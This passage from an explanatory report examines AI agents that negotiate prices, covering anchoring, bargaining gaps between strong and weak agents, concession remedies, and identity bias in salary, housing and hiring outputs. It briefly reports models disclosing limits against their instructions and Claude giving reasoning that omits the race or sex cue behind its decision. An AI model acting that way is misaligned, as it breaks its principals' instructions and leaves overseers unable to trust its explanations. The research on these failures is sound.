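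None of the sellers in these studies haggled. An agent that talks to customers may learn more about the most they will pay than a registration form can, which would bring it closer to the models in which the firm knows everything and buyers keep little of the surplus. But customers can also argue with an agent. The studies are therefore a better guide to the effects of an agent's opening offers on people than to the final price after bargaining.

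### When one concession has to go to everybody

Fairness rules also change how an agent bargains. Suppose a product costs €30 to supply and sells for €50, and a customer will pay only €45. An agent free to deal with her alone should accept, since a margin of €15 is better than no sale. But if the agent has to offer the same price to 99 comparable customers who would have paid €50, it should refuse, because it would gain €15 on her sale and lose €5 on each of theirs, or €495 in total.

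Economists call this a commitment effect, because the promise to treat everyone alike commits the firm to being tough. If k of n comparable customers would leave without the concession, it pays the firm to make it only when

k × m > (n − k) × r

where m is the margin left after the concession and r is the size of the concession. With n = 100, m = €15 and r = €5, more than 25 of the 100 would have to be ready to leave. If only 20 are, all 20 go without the product, though each of them could have struck a deal with an unconstrained agent. If 30 are, everybody gets €5 off, including the people who would never have asked.

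The rule also makes the agent's refusal to give a discount more believable than a salesperson's, which may be a bluff, because the agent would have to repeat any discount 99 times.

Contracts between businesses have long included a similar rule, the most-favoured-customer clause, in which a seller promises a buyer the best price it gives anyone else. In 1991 the US government began applying such a rule to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Makers of branded drugs had to give Medicaid at least a set discount off their average price, or match their lowest price to other buyers if that was lower. A discount for one private buyer could therefore cost the maker money on all its Medicaid sales.

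The economist Fiona Scott Morton found in a 1997 paper that the prices of branded drugs facing generic competition rose afterward, by about 4% for the median drug. Generic makers raised their prices more where they had few competitors. But the prices of brands still under patent did not rise significantly, and the prices hospitals paid changed little. The rule seems to have made some other buyers pay more, as the commitment effect predicts, without raising drug prices generally.

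The evidence applies only partly to AI agents. People set the drug prices, and the rule protected one very large buyer that was not involved in negotiating other buyers' discounts. An agent would instead have to extend a concession to many small customers. But the incentive to refuse concessions is the same, and a pricing system that calculates the exact cost of each one may respond to it more strongly than a sales manager would.

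A firm can reduce the effect by making concessions only for reasons that few customers share. Suppose ten of the 100 customers can show a competitor's quote of €45, and eight of those ten would otherwise leave. If the agent has to match the quote for all ten, the firm gains €15 on each of the eight sales it would have lost and loses €5 on each of the other two. The net gain is €110, so the agent will agree. The other 90 customers still pay €50, and whether they have a complaint depends on whether a competitor's quote is a good enough reason to treat the ten differently.

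## How bargaining gives comparable people different deals

Suppose two customers want the same chair, which costs £400 to supply, and each would pay up to £600 for it. Bargaining determines what each pays between those limits. They may pay very different prices even if the agent knows nothing else about them and sees no sign of identity, such as a name or dialect. The price can depend on the first number either side names, what the customer reveals, how long she holds out, how good her own AI agent is, and chance.

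Most experiments on these effects have AI agents negotiating on both sides, so their results apply better to firms whose customers use agents than to firms whose customers negotiate for themselves.

### The first number

People's idea of a reasonable price shifts towards the first figure they hear, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested whether language models do the same. They had models haggle over 161 items from the classified-ads site Craigslist, usually with the same model as buyer and seller. In one condition they gave the sellers no advice about how to open, and in another they told them to start above the price they hoped to get.

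One item was an apartment, with a target price of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer. Without advice, the seller opened at $2,550 and the two settled at $2,150. With the advice, the seller opened at $2,750 and they settled at $2,450, so opening $200 higher raised the final price by $300. GPT-4o played both sides here, but buyers running on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 also paid significantly more on average when the seller opened high.

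Takenami and colleagues gave the buyers a satisfaction questionnaire designed for human negotiators. In 32 of the 50 GPT-4o cases they examined closely, the buyer reported being more satisfied after the high opening price, perhaps because it had talked the seller down from a higher figure. Warning buyers about the tactic only partly protected them. Once warned, models that reason at length before answering resisted better. When the seller opened at $2,850 for the apartment, GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and OpenAI's o1 at $1,950.

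Newer models also show the effect. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each play 100 games against itself. The correlation between the opening offer and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Some of this may be an artefact, because the researchers rescaled both prices using the same randomly drawn limits, which can make them rise and fall together even if the opening offer has no influence. But in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) also found a strong link between an agent's opening offer and what it earned, in tests of models as recent as GPT-5.6 and Claude Sonnet 5.

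The customer can set the anchor too. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) tested older Gemini models as buyers of a camera. Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $444.60 on average when the seller opened at $550, $432.10 when the seller opened at $520, and $422.60 when the buyer made the first offer. The weaker Gemini 1.5 Flash paid slightly more when it went first, so going first seems to help only a buyer who picks a good opening price. TechRadar's editor could do that because they knew the lowest price on record for the mattress, which most shoppers don't know.

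### What the customer reveals

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI agents haggle over 50 products chosen at random from a set of 100 real ones, including cars, electronics and homes. Nine models, from the old GPT-3.5 to o3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1, took turns as buyer and seller. Each buyer had one of five budgets, ranging from 20% below the seller's wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. It was told to get the lowest price it could and not to reveal the budget unless necessary.

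Many buyers revealed their budget as soon as the seller asked. The seller then aimed for that figure, even when it was above the retail price, and some buyers accepted. The DeepSeek and newer OpenAI models never paid more than retail, but all the others sometimes did.

Buyers with more to spend also bargained less. They tended to accept a price once it was within their budget. Average discounts differed by up to nearly nine percentage points across budgets. Some of that gap is automatic, because a buyer who can afford only a low price either gets one or leaves. But the buyers with the biggest budgets had the same instructions as the others and could have held out for a bigger discount. A person who tells her agent she can spend £600 may therefore pay more than someone who says £500, even if the firm's agent never learns either figure.

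The firm's agent can also reveal its own limit. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. With three of the four models, the seller often disclosed its minimum early, against its instructions. People given the same task typically settled at $230,000, halfway between the limits, while GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000, the seller's minimum. If a firm's agent reveals its lowest price in some chats and not in others, the customers who hear it will pay less.

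### Persistence and effort

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents over a supply contract to measure how much being able to wait helps a negotiator. The seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and the buyer resells it for $60 and knows how much demand to expect. The two agents agree on a quantity and a payment, which determine their combined gain and how they split it.

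The prompts told both agents how much value each side would lose with every round of delay. When the buyer lost 10% a round and the seller 60%, buyers got 71% of the gain. When the figures were reversed, buyers got 40%. These rates of loss affected the split far more than anything else the researchers varied in their main experiment. A firm with thousands of customers can nearly always wait longer than a customer whose fridge has broken. In the experiment each side knew how much delay would hurt the other, whereas a firm's agent usually has to infer this, for example from a customer's mention of a deadline.

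How much a customer supervises their agent can also affect the deal they get. Pan and colleagues ran 11,200 negotiations across seven games. In some, a simulated user briefed one side's agent, answered its questions and approved the deal. In others, the agent had only written instructions. Users who took part got 13.7% more on average than those whose agents had only written instructions. Those who only gave a briefing at the start got 7.0% more, and those who replied with phrases like "I'll leave it to you" got nothing extra. The gain varied a lot by game and model. It was about 12% in a bicycle sale and 1% in a car sale, and with Claude Sonnet 5 the average gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

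### The strength of the customer's own agent

In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees in San Francisco let AI agents trade their belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the experiment, which is the best evidence so far on what happens when some people have better agents than others. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Everyone got $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack, and nobody could intervene.

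Anthropic ran four copies of the market in parallel. In two of them, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. The participants didn't know what distinguished the markets or which one would count. The one that counted was an all-Opus market. Its agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people met to swap the goods.

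The same people offered the same things in every market, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same item. Opus sellers got $2.68 more than Haiku sellers, and Opus buyers paid $2.45 less than Haiku buyers. These differences are large given the median price of $12. The same seller sold a broken folding bike to the same buyer for $65 when represented by Opus and $38 when represented by Haiku. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku.

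Hardly any participants noticed the difference in their deals. They rated each deal's fairness from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other), with 4 being balanced. Deals made by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be chance. A firm whose agent does better against customers with weak agents should therefore not expect those customers to complain.

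Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made little difference. Sellers who asked for this got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for the higher asking prices, the remaining effect was not statistically significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining didn't pay less either. Anthropic notes that other researchers have found that instructions do affect how well agents perform, so the question isn't settled.

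The participants were volunteers from one company who traded second-hand goods with colleagues, and no agent worked for a firm. The price comparison also includes only completed deals, so it could overstate Opus's advantage if Opus was better at finding good opportunities.

Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern in other companies' models, though weaker buyers lost less. When DeepSeek-R1 was both buyer and seller, the average discount was 6.1%. With GPT-3.5 as the buyer, the discount fell to 3.0% and the amount paid rose by about 2%. Changing the seller had a larger effect: DeepSeek-R1 got 17.4% off when it bought from GPT-3.5. Both sides in these tests knew the retail price, which nobody knows for a broken bike. A public list price may therefore limit how much a customer can lose by having a weak agent.

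Weak agents also agreed to deals they should have refused. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, agreed to pay more than its client's budget in 11.8% of cases, compared with 2.2% for GPT-4.1. No model did this when the budget covered the retail price, so the mistakes affected the clients with the least to spend. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) gives the example of an agent that had $500 for an iPhone and agreed to pay $900. Stronger models seem to mostly avoid these mistakes. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the weakest models made contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, while GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-Max never did when each bargained with a copy of itself.

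The gap in bargaining ability has not closed in the same way. In *E-Commerce Bench* (August 2026), a test in which 18 models each run a simulated business for a year, Claude Opus 4.7 captured 81% of the available bargaining range when buying from suppliers, and Kimi K2.6 captured 60%. Specialized training can also matter more than general ability. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a mid-sized Qwen model trained to bargain got 41% of the possible gain from a GPT-5.4 seller, while GPT-5.4 got 18% as the buyer.

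### Which company made the model

A stronger model does not always get the better deal. When each model in Liang and Xu's study bargained with a copy of itself, buyers got an average of 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen buyers did well largely because Qwen models conceded so much as sellers. Qwen3-Max kept only 27% of the gain when it sold to the strongest OpenAI and Google models. When Qwen3-Max and Gemini 3 Pro bargained with each other, the buyer got the larger share either way, 79% when Gemini was buying and 61% when Qwen was.

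These results also matter for firms, which choose the model their customers face. A GPT-5.2 buyer got 38% of the gain when the seller was also GPT-5.2 and 52% when the seller was the smaller GPT-5-mini. On the £200 gain from the chair, that difference would be worth about £29. A firm that sends some of its chats to a cheaper model could therefore charge comparable customers different prices without meaning to.

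Liang and Xu did not test Claude, and the companies have since released newer models, which may divide the gain differently. Pan and colleagues tested more recent models but paired each one only with itself, so their results do not show whether one company's models still do better against another's.

### Chance

Shah and colleagues repeated the house sale 100 times with each model, keeping the buyer, the seller, the house, the limits and the information the same. With GPT-4.1-nano on both sides, the median price was $228,500, and the middle half of the prices covered a range of about $1,700, or about 17% of the $10,000 between the two sides' limits.

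A model can have a very stable average score and still give two identical customers quite different prices. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) ran a set of 160 bargaining tasks three times with each model, and the average scores barely changed. If the deals vary independently, the average of 160 varies only 1/√160 as much as a single deal, or about a thirteenth, so a stable average doesn't show that chance has little effect on each deal.

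A firm can reduce this by lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its word choices are. But lowering it does not eliminate anchoring. When Ríos and colleagues set the temperature to zero, opening offers still predicted final prices, with correlations of 0.71 for Claude and 0.90 for Gemini.

### Which differences a firm should correct

Price differences between comparable customers are hard to defend when they come from chance or from the firm's own set-up, such as a higher opening price or a tougher model for one of them. Charging a customer more because she revealed her budget is nearly as hard to justify. It penalizes her for being frank, and customers will learn to hide things the firm's agent needs to know.

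People disagree more about whether it is fair for persistence or a stronger agent to get a customer a better deal. On one view it is fair, because a customer who haggles for an evening or briefs her agent carefully has worked for her discount. House buyers, for example, have long been free to bring a surveyor, and sellers do not compensate those who come alone. If firms cancelled out every advantage customers gained, customers would have little reason to bargain, and firms might keep the money they would otherwise have given in discounts.

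On the other view, apparent skill is mostly money and free time. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) uses its title phrase for differences in power and outcomes that come from unequal access to AI agents and from differences in the agents' quality and number. If the best agents cost more, richer people will also get lower prices. Patience depends on money too, because people with savings can wait. Project Deal adds a further problem. Someone who doesn't notice that her agent is weak won't know to replace it, so it seems odd to say that she chose her worse deal.

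The evidence partly supports each side. Pan and colleagues found that users who took part did better with the same model, so effort does affect the result. But in Project Deal a random draw decided who got Opus, so the people who got it had done nothing to earn their better prices. A good agent also doesn't have to be expensive. The bargaining model that beat GPT-5.4 is mid-sized, and a consumer group could offer something like it to everyone, although sellers could train their agents too.

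*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two remedies others have proposed: a basic agent service for everybody, and a system of credentials that lets agents deal only with others of similar ability. According to the paper, an easy solution is unlikely. The paper also leaves open whether inequality between agents would be worse than the inequalities that already exist, since agents could help ordinary people against powerful online platforms. For example, a shopper with a mediocre agent may still get a better deal than she would alone.

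Limiting how much anyone can gain by bargaining is more practical than bargaining less hard with customers who have weak agents. A firm that tried the second approach would have to work out which agent each customer was using, and strong agents would soon learn to act weak.

### Three remedies inside the negotiation

A fixed concession schedule takes the price out of the language model's hands. Nguyen, Wang and Bras (2026), in *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation*, designed one for freight brokers, who pay trucking companies to carry goods and want to pay as little as possible. A formula sets every offer, and the model, if the broker uses one, only puts it into words. As long as the target stays the same, the formula is

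offer in round t = lowest rate + (t/T)^(1/β) × (target rate − lowest rate)

Here T is the number of rounds and β determines how soon the broker raises its offer. With a lowest rate of $2,000, a target of $2,150, ten rounds and a β of 0.4, the broker offers about $2,027 in round five, $2,086 in round eight and $2,150 in round ten. Every trucking company bargaining over that load would get the same offers in the same order, whatever it wrote.

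In simulations, Nguyen and colleagues compared the formula with a language model that set its own prices. The formula saved the broker 69% of the range between its highest and lowest rates, and the model 64%. The two reached agreement about equally often. The model also went back on an earlier offer an average of 2.6 times per negotiation, which the formula never did. The model, GPT-OSS 20B, was small, so a stronger one might have done better.

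The schedule still rewards persistence. Simulated trucking companies that gave way steadily left the broker with 81% of the range. Those that opened with a high price and barely lowered it left the broker with 38%, although only about a quarter of them got a deal. A firm that wants to reward persistence less can make its concessions smaller.

Another remedy is to let the agent haggle only within a narrow band, such as £470 to £490 for the chair. This limits the effect of anchoring, candour, patience, agents and luck without the firm having to measure any of them. Separate software should check each price before the agent can agree to it, because models do not reliably keep to limits in their instructions. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, sellers running on Qwen2.5-7B sold below cost in 7.9% of cases, and even o4-mini, the most reliable, did so in 0.3%. The firm must also decide where to set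 the band, and will be tempted to set it high.

The third remedy is to give every customer the best terms the agent has already conceded to someone comparable. People who bargain badly then benefit from the concessions that better bargainers won. The table shows how each remedy might affect four comparable customers who want the chair. The schedule in this example starts at £500 and drops by £10 for each counteroffer, to a minimum of £470. The first two customers make three counteroffers each, and the other two make one each.

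| Customer | Free bargaining | Fixed schedule | £470 to £490 band | Best terms for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has a strong agent | £460 | £470 | £470 | £460 |
| Haggles patiently herself | £475 | £470 | £475 | £460 |
| Has a weak agent | £490 | £490 | £490 | £460 |
| Reveals her budget | £500 | £490 | £490 | £460 |
| Firm takes in | £1,925 | £1,920 | £1,925 | £1,840 |

The schedule and the band both halve the gap between the highest and lowest prices and cost the firm almost nothing. Under the schedule, the customer who reveals her budget pays the same as the one with the weak agent, because the formula doesn't use that information. Only the best-terms rule removes the gap completely, but it costs the firm £85. The agent may also refuse to go down to £460 for anyone because of the commitment effect.

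Chance makes the best-terms rule more expensive still. Suppose the agent's prices would otherwise fall at random, evenly spread between £460 and £500. After n customers, the lowest price so far is on average

£460 + £40 / (n + 1)

This is £464 after nine customers and £461 after 39. A busy shop would soon sell to everyone at nearly its lowest price, and a firm that expected this would raise its lowest price in advance. Early customers would also have paid more than later ones, unless the firm refunded the difference.

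For ordinary goods, a schedule of offers within a narrow band probably works best, with the same opening price and the same model for everyone in the comparator class. Customers who haggle then gain a little, and luck makes almost no difference. For debts and other essentials, the firm can skip the bargaining and open with the last offer on the schedule, so a debtor who doesn't know how to bargain gets the same plan as one who does.

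## How signs of identity change what a model offers

Two customers who bargain in the same way may get different prices if the agent can infer who they are. A name, a stated sex, a dialect, an address or a fact remembered from an earlier chat can change the figure a language model produces, even if nobody tells the model to use it. Most of the evidence comes from models that advise people or screen applicants, but a firm's agent bargains against the person, so the same cue could have a smaller, larger or opposite effect on its offers.

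### Salary advice for men and women

*AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) describes two large tests of salary advice. The first used 6,000 open-ended requests modelled on managers' questions to an AI negotiation coach. The candidates were equally qualified, stated whether they were a man or a woman, were 35 or 45 years old, and wanted one of three jobs, such as marketing manager. Men got higher salary recommendations than women for every combination of job and age, by an average of $2,408.

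In the second test, Born and colleagues sent 20,000 requests each to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. This time only a first name and matching pronouns indicated the candidate's sex. All four models gave men higher salary targets, but the gap ranged from $1,594 with Llama to $15,915 with Claude. The average gap was $5,820, but Claude accounts for about two-thirds of it, so the average doesn't describe any particular model well. The models also gave men a wider salary range to negotiate within. Claude's range was $60,596 wide for men and $53,704 wide for women.

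The advice differed on other terms too. In the first test, advice to women contained 80% of the mentions of childcare support and 69% of those of parental leave, and advice to men contained 89% of the mentions of client engagement and 61% of those of stock options. In the second, the models ranked 25 terms by priority, and every term except wellness programmes ranked significantly differently for men and women. The models ranked remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options, relocation help and pay rises higher for men. Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with earning money for a family or caring for one. The more strongly they linked a term with caring, the more the models tended to favour it for women.

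Born and colleagues argue that the models were applying a group average to individuals, since these candidates had said nothing about their families or preferences. The models may have been predicting what people want, as women may on average value flexible work more than men do. But a woman who wants stock options gets worse advice because of what other women want, and she can't see what a man with her CV was told.

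*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (Sorokovikova, Eremenko and colleagues, 2025) found similar gaps in older models, and tested ethnicity and migration status as well as sex. The researchers asked four models, including Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o Mini, to recommend salaries for junior and senior jobs in five fields in Denver. They described the user in a single phrase, such as "a Hispanic person" or "a migrant", and repeated each question 30 times. Of 400 comparisons between two descriptions, 111 showed a significant difference. Women often got lower figures than men, and refugees mostly got lower figures than expatriates. When the researchers combined the descriptions with the highest and lowest averages, a "male Asian expatriate" was recommended a significantly higher salary than a "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons.

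Sorokovikova and colleagues also had the models answer exam questions as if they were these different people. Accuracy differed significantly in only five of 720 comparisons. A developer that tested its model only on exam questions could easily have missed the gaps in salary advice.

Unequal advice can lead to unequal deals even if the firm's agent treats everyone alike, because opening offers influence final prices when AI agents bargain. If an AI adviser recommends that a woman ask for $5,000 less than a comparable man, the employer may still pay her less even if its agent responds to every candidate by the same rule.

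### How a cue becomes a different number

A language model produces a price by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, based on everything it has been shown, including the customer's name. The model has learned from writing in which names are associated with particular places, jobs and incomes, so changing the name can change the probability of each price.

The effect can be invisible in any single answer. In *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*, Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) found that ChatGPT tended to recommend salaries in steps of $5,000. Suppose a model always recommends either $135,000 or $140,000, and picks the higher figure for 60% of men and 40% of women. The average recommendation is then $1,000 higher for men, but each answer looks ordinary.

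Occasionally the model states the assumption that connects the name to the price. In *What's in a Name?*, Salinas, Haim and Nyarko (2025) asked GPT-4 what a buyer should offer for a house in Austin, Texas, described by its size and age, and varied only the owner's name. GPT-4 suggested $302,528 on average for names that Americans mostly associate with white people, and $275,710 for names they mostly associate with Black people. Some of its answers stated the assumption that the white owner lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot.

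The cue can also come from an earlier conversation. Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that few people would describe themselves as a female Hispanic refugee when asking about a salary, but an assistant with a memory may have learned those facts at different times. They did not test this. A firm's agent that remembers its customers would have the same kind of information, along with their addresses and past purchases.

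### The 2024 audits and what came after

Both Salinas and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues first released their results in 2024, and each tested a model on the opposite side from the person whose identity varied. Their tests are therefore closer to the situation of a firm's agent than the newer studies of advice are.

Salinas and colleagues collected 168,000 answers from GPT-4, using 40 names and 42 prompts. In some prompts, the user wanted to buy something from a named person and asked how much to offer first, so a lower figure was worse for that person. The table shows the average first offers for a bicycle.

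| What GPT-4 knew | White man's name | Black man's name | White woman's name | Black woman's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the owner's name | $226 | $86 | $81 | $61 |
| Name, make, model and year | $351 | $340 | $332 | $336 |
| The same, plus a guide value of $500 | $396 | $394 | $394 | $393 |

When the prompt identified the bicycle, the gap between GPT-4's offers for white and Black men's names fell from $140 to $11. This suggests that most of the original gap came from assumptions about the bicycle rather than about Black owners' willingness to accept less. When the prompt included the guide value, the gap nearly vanished. The same happened with the house, but for a car with a guide value of $15,000, the average offer was still $12,475 for white men's names and $12,258 for Black men's.

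A firm's agent usually works from a list price and a lowest price, so names may affect it less than they affect a model given no figures. But the agent still has to decide when to make a concession, and the figures themselves can reflect past inequality. In the same study's hiring prompts, for example, the guide figure was the candidate's previous salary.

Geiger and colleagues tested the same job at Google from both sides of the negotiation, sending 98,800 prompts to each of four versions of ChatGPT. When the user was the applicant, all four recommended about $1,000 more for "he/him" than for "she/her". When the user was the hiring manager, no version showed a significant gap between "he" and "she". GPT-4o did suggest that managers offer women $551 more, a gap that would have been significant under the usual threshold but not under the much stricter one the researchers chose.

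The difference between the advice to the applicant and to the manager may come from wording, because the applicant gave their pronouns in a separate sentence while the manager only used one in passing. The study therefore doesn't establish that a model working for the employer ignores the candidate's sex. It does show that a gap in advice to one side of a negotiation can be absent or reversed in advice to the other.

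Later work has confirmed that models tend to tell men to ask for more, including newer models and many besides ChatGPT. Born and colleagues measured gaps larger than $1,000, but they used different jobs and prompts, so this doesn't prove that the bias has grown. Their main contribution is evidence on terms other than salary. The findings on race are less consistent. Salinas and colleagues found that names associated with Black people did worse in most of the situations they tested, but later research on hiring found that models favoured Black candidates.

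### Dialect and neighbourhood

The way customers write can signal their identity even if they never give a name. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) compared 260 statements in four kinds of English. The African American and standard American versions came from an existing collection based on tweets. A language model produced the versions in standard Nigerian English and Nigerian Pidgin, and two native speakers of Nigerian English checked them. Abdullah and Orji had ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download) assess the speaker as a tenant, a neighbour or a roommate, and measured how likely each model was to use adjectives such as "reliable" or "lazy".

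When describing tenants, the models were about 20% less likely to choose a positive adjective for speakers of African American English than for people who said the same thing in standard American English. They were about 20% more likely to choose a negative one for speakers of Nigerian Pidgin. The adjectives that became more common by the widest margin were "corrupt" and "lazy" for speakers of Nigerian Pidgin, and "unstable" for speakers of African American English. The models described speakers of standard Nigerian English more favourably than speakers of standard American English as tenants but not as neighbours, so they were not simply harsher on anyone who sounded Nigerian.

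These results need some caution because Abdullah and Orji found in the same test that trivial differences, such as liking red or liking blue, changed the adjectives too. The effects of dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as those of trivial differences. Some pairs of opposites also became more probable together, such as "loud" and "quiet" for Pidgin-speaking roommates, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The study measured the probability of words and did not test whether a model would reject a tenant or charge them more.

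Their study builds on a 2024 paper by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, which found that models linked African American English with strongly negative adjectives but gave more favourable ones when the prompt mentioned race explicitly. An audit that tests for bias only by stating a customer's race could therefore miss bias triggered by the customer's dialect.

Identity can also affect which options people see. In US housing, "steering" means guiding buyers towards areas according to their race, which the Fair Housing Act forbids. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, to recommend postcodes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles and New York. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of unstated race. In all four cities, at least one model pointed Black buyers to areas with more Black residents and white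 buyers to areas with more white residents.

Adding the buyer's preferences usually increased the number of models that steered buyers by race. When buyers in Chicago wanted somewhere suitable for a family, GPT-4o and Claude sent Black buyers to mostly Black areas on the South Side, which often had lower incomes and fewer homeowners, and sent other buyers mainly to the North Side. Preferences about budget and commuting distance led to little steering except in Houston. Vague wishes such as "safety" or "community" leave more for the model to interpret, and it may interpret them differently for different people.

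The pattern also varied by city. In Houston, adding preferences led models to recommend areas with fewer Black residents to Black buyers, so a firm can't assume that an agent tested in one city will behave the same way elsewhere. The models are now old, and Samad and colleagues stated each buyer's race outright, which real buyers rarely do.

An agent that sells broadband or insurance could do something similar by suggesting the basic plan to one customer and the premium plan to another with the same needs. Each might get the standard price for the plan, so checking prices alone would not reveal the difference.

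### Telling a model to ignore identity

A firm's cheapest remedy is to instruct the agent not to discriminate. Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested such instructions in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, using models that decide which job applicants to interview. They changed the names on real CVs to suggest that the applicant was a Black or white man or woman, and tried four anti-bias instructions, from a short reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fairness principles.

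The instructions worked in simple prompts, where the four open-weight models invited Black and white candidates at rates within 2 percentage points of each other. Karvonen and Marks then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With a description of Meta and the same instructions, Mistral Small's gap grew from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points.

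The gaps favoured Black candidates over white ones and, usually by less, women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. Having the commercial models reason before answering removed the gap, but adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. A firm that tests its instructions in a bare prompt therefore can't rely on the result once it adds its brand guidelines, sales targets and product details.

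For 63 CVs, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or sex, but its reasoning mentioned neither. So a firm that wants to be an accountable advocate, with a true reason for every difference in terms, can't get that reason by asking the model.

Karvonen and Marks had more success when they changed the model's internal calculations. As a model reads text, it represents each piece as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations for text about Black and white people, and used the difference as a "direction" that stands for race. They did the same for sex. While the model was reading a CV, they moved its activations to the midpoint between the two groups along each direction. For one direction, the formula is

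v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

Here v is the original list of numbers, v′ is the edited list, u is the direction (scaled to length one) and b is the midpoint. If text about white people averages 6 along the direction and text about Black people averages 2, the edit sets every candidate's value along that direction to 4 and leaves the components at right angles to it unchanged.

The edit cut the gaps to under 2.5 points in every test, and usually to under 1. It also worked when the CV had no revealing name but mentioned an alumni group at a historically Black college, a clue that removing names would have left in place. Two of the four models lost less than half a point on a general knowledge test, while the worst affected, Gemma-3 12B, lost 3.7 points.

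A firm can make this edit only if it has access to the model's internals. A firm that uses GPT or Claude over the internet would need the developer to do it. Karvonen and Marks tested the edit only on interview decisions, and only for differences between Black and white candidates and between men and women. Whether it would also equalize prices is an open question, particularly in a long conversation where the customer's dialect and circumstances keep giving the model new cues about their identity.

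### The missing experiment

No published study appears to vary a buyer's identity and record the price that a seller's AI agent accepts. Several come close. *AgentFairBench* (2026) tests agents' decisions about hiring and lending. In *PrefBench* (2026), language models are given a description of each simulated buyer and sell them customized vehicles. It measures the sellers' profit across 7,500 negotiations but doesn't compare buyers who differ only in identity. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) has agents set a price for each customer but identifies customers only by number, so identity can't affect the results.

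*How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) varies the buyer's personality. Altruistic buyers often paid more, especially to competitive or cunning sellers. But the personality was an instruction to the model playing the buyer, so it changed how the buyer bargained. A test of identity, which is still missing, would have to keep the buyer's behavior the same and change only who the buyer seems to be.

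The test could use a chair that costs £400 to supply. The firm's agent would have a list price of £600, a lowest price of £450, and the brand guidelines and sales targets that a real shop would include. A script would play the customer, offering £460, then £480, then £500 in the same words every time. Only the name would change, say from Claire to Latoya. The agent might accept £480 from Claire but hold out for £500 from Latoya. Because the agent's answers also vary by chance, the researchers would need many repetitions, and some comparisons between names that suggest the same sex and race.

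Further rounds could replace the name with a dialect, an address or a remembered fact. The addresses compared would need to have the same delivery costs, or the agent would have a legitimate reason to charge more for one of them. Dialect is harder to test, because the wording has to change while the offers and the politeness stay the same. A final round could let a person or another AI agent reply freely, since a colder tone from the seller might make some customers give up sooner. That would be more realistic, but it would no longer separate the seller's behaviour from the buyer's.

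The researchers should also have the same model advise Claire and Latoya on what to offer for the chair. This would show whether the gaps in the advice studies also appear when an agent is selling to them. The direction of any gap is hard to predict. A model that associates a name with a low income might charge that customer less because it expects her to have less to spend, or concede less because it expects her to know less about prices. Training against discrimination might also lead it to favour her, as may have happened in the hiring tests.

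The record should cover the rest of the conversation as well as the price. An agent may mention free delivery to one customer and not to another, or end one conversation a round earlier. These differences could appear even where a fixed schedule sets every offer without using the customer's name, because the model still generates everything else the agent says.

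## Comparing contracts that differ in more than price

An agent that charges Claire and Latoya the same £500 for a chair may still give them different deals. Claire might get 60 days to return it and Latoya 14. The agent could also ask only one of them for a deposit, offer only one a longer warranty, or let only one pay over a year. Comparing only the prices would miss these differences. It could also wrongly suggest unfair treatment when a customer pays more in return for better terms.

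### Converting each term into money

One way to compare contracts is to work out what each term will cost the customer on average and add that to the price:

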